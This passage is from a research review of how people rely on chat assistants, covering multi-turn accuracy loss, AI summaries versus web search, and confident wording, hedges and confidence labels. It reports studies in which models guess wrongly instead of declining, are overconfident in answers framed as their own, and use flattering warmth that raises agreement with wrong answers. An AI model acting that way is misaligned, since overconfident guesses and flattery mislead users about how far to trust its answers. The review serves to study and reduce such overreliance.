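The conversations are also old for this field, dating from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that this will necessarily help users. A later product, ChatGPT Health, advised care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department, according to an evaluation cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In borderline cases, its advice was also much more likely to change, usually towards less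 urgent care, when the account included friends or family playing down the symptoms. So a newer system's advice can still depend on what a patient happens to mention.

### Models do worse when a task arrives in pieces

Suppose someone asks a model how long a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour will take to make 60. The answer is three hours. If the next message adds that two melt every 15 minutes, the answer becomes five. The sum is easy if the model gets all this information at once, but if it has already answered "three", it also has to detect that its earlier work is now wrong.

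In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on about 600 tasks, including short programs, database queries, school maths and summaries. They split each instruction into pieces, and a second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the original instruction in one message. When they received all the pieces as a list in one message, scores fell by only about 5%, so the rewording introduced by splitting the instructions explains little of the drop.

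The team then tried repeating the information. These are GPT-4o's average scores, out of 100, on four of the tasks:

| How GPT-4o received the task | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list, one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated at the end | 76.6 |

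In the last row, the final message listed everything GPT-4o needed, yet the model scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. The earlier exchange, which was still in the transcript, seems to have interfered. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer complete answers too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers even after new information had made them wrong. They therefore advise users to ask the model to collect everything said so far and to take that summary to a new chat.

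Spreading a task over several turns mainly made models less consistent. A model's best attempts were only about 16% worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. Two people could give a model the same facts in the same order and get very different results.

The user was simulated, but the models' poor results weren't simply a product of the test design. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had trouble even when a task was split into only two pieces. The scoring was also generous, because a model could answer after every turn and keep its best score. Only translation showed no clear loss when the text arrived a few sentences at a time. Each new sentence can mostly be translated on its own, whereas a new condition in a maths problem changes the whole answer.

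### Have newer models fixed this?

Newer models lose less accuracy when a problem is discussed turn by turn, but they still lose some. When Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop in accuracy was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. In a similar test by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o.

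The improvement looks larger in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), which tested whether models would refrain from choosing wrong answers to medical questions. GPT-4o's score fell by 16.8 percentage points when the options were presented one after another instead of all together, while GPT-5.2's fell by only 2.3.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused its failures. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. On tasks with a plain right or wrong answer, the change corrected about half of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. Some of those reversals were probably due to chance, because repeating an edit did not always give the same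 result. Earlier replies evidently affect later ones, but they include useful work as well as mistakes, so deleting them all is a poor general fix.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models a search system and questions that required facts from several documents. Revealing a question over several turns lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points out of 100, while the smaller Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7.

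Much of that loss came from the wording. Rewriting a question as conversational fragments lowered scores by about 5.8 points on average across the seven search methods, even when the fragments arrived together. Spreading the fragments over several turns raised scores by about 0.6 points, probably because each turn brought another search. Without any search system, the rewording lowered scores by 2.5 points and the turns lowered them by a further 1.5. For an assistant that looks things up, people's loose phrasing in chat may therefore do more harm than spreading a question over several turns.

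Presenting tasks over several turns can also help. In *ChainWorld* (2026), GPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 completed more chains of desktop tasks when they received the tasks one at a time than when they got the whole list at the start. Timing may not be the only cause, because the models could also divide their permitted steps differently in the two versions. Still, the result fits the translation exception, since a chain of separate tasks doesn't require a model to keep revising one answer. However, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative performance drops of up to roughly 30% when the user's aims change along the way.

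*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5's score on real patients' question threads fell from 75.2 points on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. A falling score is weaker evidence of lost information when the questions also change, because the follow-up questions may be harder.

### When the assistant asks first

An assistant could ask for details that users don't know to mention. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. In their main study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both this assistant and the ordinary model, in random order. The new assistant's first reply included a specific clarifying question in 88% of conversations, against 8% for the ordinary model. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns instead of 3.3, and users answered the questions with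 details they might not otherwise have given.

Participants found the questioning assistant more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which one to use next time. The study didn't assess whether either assistant's information was correct, or whether people understood their condition better afterwards.

Where the questions appeared on the screen seems to have mattered. In an early pilot, the assistant asked several questions before answering. All ten participants replied, and eight preferred this to an immediate answer. In the next pilot, the questions came in the middle or at the end of long replies, and only one person in ten answered them directly. Another took them for "rhetorical questions". For the main study, Sayres and colleagues therefore moved the answer to a side column and kept the questions in the conversation. This may well have helped,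 but because the study changed the model's behaviour and the layout together, it can't show which one people liked.

Just telling a model to ask more questions may not work either. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which that instruction made models perform worse. The model has to ask the right questions and use the answers. *CARE-Bench* suggests that when someone describes symptoms incompletely, a few targeted questions with a brief safety warning may be better than a long reply that mixes self-care tips, emergency advice and follow-up questions.

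*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has since tested a more structured approach in a larger trial. It offered 5,960 US adults help preparing for a doctor's appointment from either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two assistants that followed set steps. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better matched to each patient's circumstances, and about equally safe. Participants who had these conversations were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. These results are encouraging for a tool meant to help people talk to a doctor, but feeling prepared is a much easier test than the one Bean and colleagues set, where users had to name a relevant condition themselves.

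## Do people learn less from one written answer than from a set of sources?

People who get a single answer from a chatbot don't have to read, compare and combine sources as they would with a page of search links. In the largest set of experiments comparing the two, people who learned from an AI summary then wrote shorter and more generic advice than people who used links, even when both groups had the same facts available. But summaries save a lot of time, and people make simple decisions about as well with an accurate summary as with a search engine. Adding links to a summary helps less than one might expect, because few people open them.

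### Advice on planting a vegetable garden

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about a topic from either a language model or ordinary Google links, then wrote advice on it for a friend. They could search or prompt for as long as they liked (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*).

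In the first experiment described in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users wrote thinner advice, but this may have been because ChatGPT gave them less varied information. In the second experiment, 1,979 people therefore typed a single query and all received the same prepared results, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third, everyone used Google to learn about a healthier lifestyle, but some read standard results and others read AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its links. The people who read summaries did worse in both the second and third experiments.

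AI Overview gives its answer on a search page, without a conversation. The loss in learning therefore seems to come from the ready-made answer rather than the conversation, so it could happen with a search engine as much as with a chatbot.

Melumad and Yun found that people who used AI summaries said they had learned fewer new things and felt less ownership of the advice they wrote. They also spent less time learning and writing. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like other people's. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 readers in one experiment, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, rated the advice based on AI summaries as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

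The paper's abstract and Melumad's summary give the direction of these differences but not their size. Samples this large can detect small effects, so "shallower" may mean only a little shallower.

### Is the missing work the cause?

Melumad and Yun's explanation is that links make people do work that a summary does for them. Someone given links to gardening sites has to choose which to open, notice where the sites disagree, and turn the information into a plan. In an announcement by New Mexico State University, where he teaches, Yun says that AI systems "don't just find information, they pre-package it". *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar idea, that chatbots are efficient but lead people to process information less deeply.

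The experiment with identical facts makes it unlikely that people wrote thinner advice just because ChatGPT had told them less. But people with a summary also spent less time learning, which could explain the difference, since anyone who studies a topic for less time will probably know less about it. This fits Melumad and Yun's account, because a summary may be what makes people stop early. If time is the cause, a user who questions a chatbot for as long as she would have spent reading websites should learn just as much, but she would still learn less if the cause is missing the work of combining sources. Both explanations remain possible because participants decided when to stop. Giving both groups the same ten minutes would help to separate them.

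Low stakes could also exaggerate the difference. Participants earned the same however good their advice was, and in the early experiments the friend was imaginary. Someone with no reason to try hard may stop at a summary, whereas a page of links requires at least some reading. Hedrih reports that the results held when the topics were highly relevant to participants personally. That weakens the objection, but personal interest in a topic is not the same incentive as having to pass an exam on it.

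Some of the evidence is people's own opinions of how much they had learned. The people given summaries thought they had learned less, even though the fluency of the summaries should have inflated their opinions.

The written advice is better evidence, but it reflects effort as well as knowledge. Someone who didn't care much about the task might know a lot about compost and still write only three lines. Similarity between people's advice is an even weaker sign of shallow knowledge, because people who read the same summary will write more similar advice than people who open different websites. A closed-book test a week later would measure knowledge more directly. So far, there is good evidence that summaries lead people to write thinner advice, but the evidence that people also learn less from them is weaker.

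### Faster decisions, unless the answer is wrong

People often just want to choose correctly, not gain deep knowledge. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery business and choose between pairs of SUVs. The better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in prose. The researchers prevented the tool from holding a conversation so that any difference would come from the kind of answer, not from the chat.

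| | Ordinary search | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on four easy choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on a choice where the model tended to err | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The AI tool halved the time people took, without a significant difference in accuracy on the easy choices (p = 0.33). The last choice included a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to mix up its seats-up and seats-down cargo space.

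Of the 51 people using the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer to that question, and all 27 accepted it. Many of them had pasted the whole question into the box, and none rephrased it or looked up one of the cars separately. The 11 people who used four or more queries all received accurate figures and chose correctly. Afterwards, the AI and search groups rated their results as equally reliable.

The fall from 93% to 47% can't be due entirely to the format, because the model's mistake also contributed. People using ordinary search may never have seen the false figure. A fairer test of the format would be to put the same false figure on one of the web pages and count how many searchers noticed that other pages contradicted it. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that a results page lets people see whether sources agree, which a single answer does not.

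A second experiment, with 120 participants, tested whether colour highlighting could make up for this. The model, GPT-3, assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces. One group saw figures with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red and the others in green. A second group saw only the red highlights, and a third saw plain text. On the question the model tended to get wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

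The highlights worked mainly by prompting people to check again. In the two groups that saw highlights, 15 of the 31 participants who began the hard task by asking for the full comparison then asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 5 of 24 on an earlier easy task. Accuracy on the easy tasks stayed about the same, and people didn't rate the tool as significantly less reliable.

Colouring the text is a simple change that brought a large improvement, but the researchers had made the highlights unusually reliable. They gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first query of the hard task, so its errors usually came with low confidence. If a model assigns high confidence to a wrong figure, the same system will colour it green. The study also used models available in spring 2023, before assistants routinely searched the web and cited what they found.

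### Links that few people open

Melumad and Yun tested a version of ChatGPT that supplied live web links alongside its summaries. Its users still reported shallower knowledge than people who used standard Google. Of roughly 800 participants, only about one in four clicked even one link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that following the links would give chatbot users some of the benefits of searching.

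*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four designs for displaying sources to test whether the design affects how much people use them. The 372 participants questioned an assistant about a policy issue, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay in an editor beside the chat. Each source had a card with its title, website and a snippet of text. The table gives averages per person.

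| Where the source cards appeared | Reading sessions | Total time reading sources | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a list behind a button | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
| When the pointer rested on a citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| In a list below each reply | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| In a sidebar level with each citation | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

The assistant showed each person about 26 citations, but in every group people opened less than one source per message on average. They cited more sources than they opened, so many must have relied on the snippet or on the assistant's account of the source. Real users might open even fewer, because the study required everyone to cite at least four sources. Users with the hidden list often had to click to see anything about a source, so their high figures don't necessarily show greater curiosity.

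The sidebar helped only in conversations with many citations. He and Liu used a language model to score how well each essay combined its sources. They estimated that the sidebar led to lower scores than the hidden list when there were few citations, and to equal scores at about 22. They suggest that the sidebar works as an external memory, so people don't have to keep track of all the evidence themselves. But they didn't randomise the number of citations, which depended on what each person asked, and people who got more citations may also have been better at using them. The experiment also had no group without sources and no group using ordinary search, so it can't show whether any of the citation designs makes up for the loss that Melumad and Yun found.

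Trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the four designs. He and Liu take this as a sign that designers can make sources more prominent without putting people off. However, people found the sidebar less useful than the hidden list when it had few citations to show.

### Some people always check and others never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or use other tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

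Of the 199 people, 82 consulted an ordinary website for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. The chatbot's answers cited sources, but those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited.

Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the answer. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether someone visited an ordinary website (p = 0.92). People were more likely to visit one when they thought the question would be hard for a chatbot, and less likely if they trusted chatbots more. One participant, who uses ChatGPT throughout the day, wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it."

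Visiting more websites didn't predict better answers. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. For one question, the correct answer was that Colombia has the most plant biodiversity in South America after Brazil, but Wikipedia's list ranked Venezuela above Colombia. A user who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could therefore find support for it.

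People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual (p = 0.978). Perhaps people who seek a second AI opinion are also better at judging answers. Yazan and colleagues suggest using other AI tools to check answers, which seems premature given these results.

About half the participants used a warm version of the chatbot. It opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further, but otherwise gave the same answer as the neutral version. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.030), which would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust.

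Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth made people agree more with the chatbot's wrong answers, but the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may make people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right. It had no detectable effect on accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so a person could reject the chatbot's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

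The sample was probably unusual, because most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. The chatbot was also wrong far more often than a good assistant would be on everyday questions. The researchers had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of the six questions themselves.

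### When a single answer is the better choice

Melumad recommends AI for quick factual questions, but not as the only source for someone who wants deep knowledge that they can apply elsewhere. Other experiments support the first half of that advice. Yazan and colleagues describe a study by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which chatbot users visited fewer websites than Google users but did just as well at picking the best of several options. In another study, by Liang and colleagues (2025), people completed 24 tasks with both Bing Chat and Bing Search. They did equally well with each, but Bing Chat took less effort and made them feel more successful.

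Spatharioti and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the trade-off between speed and accuracy. If someone made 100 choices like those in the study, including ten of a kind the AI tool tends to get wrong, she would get about 90 right with the tool and 92 with ordinary search, but the tool would save her three hours. Most people would accept that for choosing where to eat. The time saved wouldn't be worth it if one of the extra mistakes could cost her a lot of money, especially if she didn't know which choices to check.

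People may also use some of the time they save to read further. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied web use outside the laboratory and found that language-model use was associated with individuals exploring more of the web. This correlation may not be causal, since someone starting a large project may turn to both chatbots and websites. But an experiment that gives people one tool and one topic would miss any reading they do afterwards.

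## Does confident wording make users trust wrong answers?

Confident wording makes users trust wrong answers more, especially when they have no other way to check them. People believe an answer more when it comes with "I am sure" than with "I am not sure", and models' ordinary explanations contain little sign of doubt even when the model is likely to be wrong. People are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matches how likely the model is to be right. Most remedies researchers have tried don't achieve this, often because the warnings don't reliably indicate which answers are wrong.

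### Internal confidence and the words users see

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to 100%, and used the highest as the model's internal confidence. For trivia questions with short answers, they had the model answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false".

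Users normally don't see these numbers. The study's 301 US participants each read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Some saw academic and professional multiple-choice questions answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and were told not to look anything up.

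In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, the researchers prompted the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and 179 people read the resulting explanations. Each tone came as a long explanation, a short one and a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]," which made nine versions.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the tone always matched the model's internal confidence. The table shows calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, and discernment (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

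| Model and measure | Internal confidence | Users, default wording | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discernment | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, discernment | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, discernment | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

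With the default wording, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. Changing the wording to match that confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap.

Steyvers and colleagues tested matched wording by reanalysing ratings from the second experiment, so no participant used an assistant with matched wording. They kept the ratings where the tone suited the model's internal confidence and discarded the rest. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as suitable at 65% confidence or below and "sure" above 75%. They chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same ratings, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would be with new users. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discernment for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than 0.589.

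The prompts changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. When prompted for doubts about a correct physics answer, GPT-3.5 wrote that two carts that had stuck together might be moving in different directions. One short version ended by naming a different option as the correct answer. A follow-up with 81 people isolated the effect of tone better, because the models rewrote their default explanations in each tone and kept more of the content. Discernment with matched wording was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2, so changing the tone seems to be enough to produce most of the benefit.

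The calibration figures depend partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that were hard for the models, so GPT-4o mini was right on only 63% of the trivia questions that people saw, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident in it. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

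People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. GPT-3.5's long explanations were about 115 words, compared with 9 for a bare statement. The extra reasoning didn't help people spot errors. Discernment was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with moderate statistical evidence that there was no real difference. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the answers either.

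Better discernment didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped people tell which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to replace them. Outside the laboratory, they could have looked the answer up.

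Newer models have replaced all three, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about today's assistants. The finding about readers should hold for longer, because it concerns how people respond to "I am sure" and to a long explanation.

### Models are more confident in answers presented as their own

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its internal probabilities warrant. Training may reward the detailed, convincing explanations that human raters prefer. Once a model has produced an answer, it may also tend to generate text that supports it, much as people defend choices they have already made.

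More recent research supports something like the second idea. Developers turn a text predictor into a chat assistant by training it further to follow instructions. Applications then put each message into a chat template, hidden formatting that marks whether the user or the assistant wrote it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of each step on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On multiple-choice questions, the extra training raised calibration error by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the chat template added another 2.7.

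The researchers then showed each model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either as the assistant's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answers when these appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Calibration error was also 10 to 26 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with confidence 8 to 22 points higher.

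The researchers supplied these answers instead of letting the models choose them, and presented all four options in turn, so three out of four were wrong. A consistent model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The two prompts also differed by a few words, such as "your answer" and "the answer", which may explain some of the difference. However, the bias also appeared on maths problems and on questions without answer options.

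This error arises in the model, but the chat format contributes to it by giving the model the role of assistant. It matters for any product that shows a confidence score, because the easiest way to get one is to ask the assistant how sure it is of the answer it just gave. To correct the error, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues present the answer as the user's and ask again. A developer could do this without changing anything on the screen.

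### How often current models guess

When a model doesn't have an answer, declining to give one protects users better than any choice of tone. Current models differ widely in how often they decline. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm reports what share the model answered wrongly instead of declining.

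Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" to mean how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). This rate is different from the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that knew the answer to 90% of questions and guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong about 6% of the time overall.

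The test also doesn't measure how confident the guesses sound. But a rate of 4% shows that a model can decline nearly all the questions it would otherwise get wrong. When a model guesses more often than that, users need some sign of which answers are guesses.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

The simplest way to express doubt is with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", and the exact wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Even when the answer began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, people relied on it 68% of the time.

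Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in a more realistic setting. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies. Half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges, another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and a third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". In both hedging groups, the researchers hedged a random half of the answers, whether right or wrong.

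People who saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, while people who saw no hedges answered 63.9% correctly. People who saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", answered 67.9% correctly, which was not a significant improvement over no hedges. The two hedging groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

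The researchers also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. Because the questions were yes-or-no, anyone who got a question wrong when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer.

| Type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
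| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

Both kinds of hedge reduced overreliance more than they increased underreliance, so discernment improved, though only by a few points. This result is exploratory, and any improvement is surprising because the hedges were placed at random and couldn't show people which answers were wrong. People must have found that out by other means, such as searching. Participants in the first-person group reported using their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones.

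This may explain why Kim and colleagues' participants gave better answers while those in the Steyvers experiments did not, since a hedge is useful to someone who can act on it. Participants also seem to have become more careful in general. People in the first-person group accepted 56.4% of unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw hedges.

People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. One participant called the system "very non-committal". Some thought it hedged to avoid blame, which would give them little reason to check a particular answer.

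People with no AI did best, getting 74.2% right, because the AI in the study gave so many wrong answers. An assistant that was usually right would have compared more favourably. The high error rate probably also exaggerated the benefit of hedging, since participants had far more errors to catch than most users would.

### The same warning under every answer

Many products display a permanent reminder that the AI can make mistakes. The reminder is the same for every answer, so it can't show users which ones to doubt. It might make people more careful in general, but the evidence for that is weak.

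*Always Check Important Information!* describes three experiments on scientific information written by AI, in which the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text. In an experiment by Metzger and colleagues (2024), telling people about possible errors did not affect their trust, while an authoritative style increased it, according to the abstract. The experiment is nevertheless sometimes cited as evidence that disclaimers about a model's limitations reduce excessive trust. No one has shown that these disclaimers helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

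### Uncertainty scores, diagrams and highlighted words

A chat answer often contains several claims, some much more doubtful than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps people find the doubtful ones. Their 192 participants answered medical questions similar to those in Kim and colleagues' study, again with an AI that was wrong half the time. The answers came from GPT-4o mini and had the same content in every group.

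One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. A third saw individual words shaded in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. The fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
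|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Diagram of claims | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

None of the displays significantly improved discernment or accuracy. The shaded words increased people's agreement with the AI by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. The score for the whole answer produced the smallest difference in agreement between right and wrong answers, although this could be chance. People who saw the score or the diagram were less confident in their own final answers.

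The diagram also made people check less. They clicked a link to a source on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for the group without uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. Neither their accuracy nor the time they spent changed significantly. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer's reliability without outside help, but that should have made them more accurate or at least faster. The detailed display may instead have made people feel that the checking had been done.

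Poor uncertainty estimates probably contributed to these results. The researchers kept the models' scores as they were, including high confidence in wrong answers, because real products would have the same problem. Spatharioti and colleagues' coloured highlights worked better, but their model usually gave its wrong answers low confidence scores. Word probabilities can also be low when the fact is not in doubt, for example when a model splits the probability between "big" and "large".

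The three displays differed in level of detail, appearance, and how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. This version of the word-level display didn't help, but the study can't show that its level of detail was the reason.

### Confidence labels

In *When Should I Trust This?*, the largest experiment on the subject, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 adult AI users in the US a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The questions covered how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, and how much of a blood-pressure drug to take. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose five times too high. Most answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a sentence in the reply.

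People rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the marking affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, and the marking had a similar effect on right and wrong answers. A label could therefore make it slightly easier to tell right answers from wrong ones if it was usually accurate, but would make it harder if it was often wrong.

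Once the researchers told people whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Trust depended instead on whether the chatbot had been right, and it fell by an average of 1.4 points when the chatbot had been wrong. Overall, people who had seen a high-confidence marking lost slightly more trust than those who had seen a low one.

The experiment was a weak test of whether labels are useful. Each person saw a single screenshot, so nobody could learn whether "high confidence" was a reliable sign. They also had no reason to act on the label, since they were rating someone else's question.

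Even an accurate label might mislead people who misunderstand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A short explanation beside the number might help, but the experiment didn't test one.

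### The cost of hedging too often

One objection to all these remedies is that developers will attach warnings to everything, and users will then either ignore them or start rejecting good answers. The findings on disclaimers are consistent with users ignoring warnings, although none of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether they stop noticing hedges. There is also some evidence that hedges lead users to reject good answers. In Kim and colleagues' study, impersonal hedges reduced acceptance of right answers from 94.8% to 83.1%.

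Hedging helps users when it marks the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, and hedges on 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 20 of the 80 right ones. Its unhedged answers are then right 92% of the time and its hedged ones 57% of the time, so users know which answers to check. If it hedged on all 100, users couldn't use the hedges to pick out the doubtful answers and would have no reason to pay attention to them.

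Hedging also becomes harder to get right as models improve. Suppose a better assistant gets 95 of 100 answers right and hedges on the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before. A user who rejected every hedged answer would then reject about 24 right answers and 4 wrong ones.

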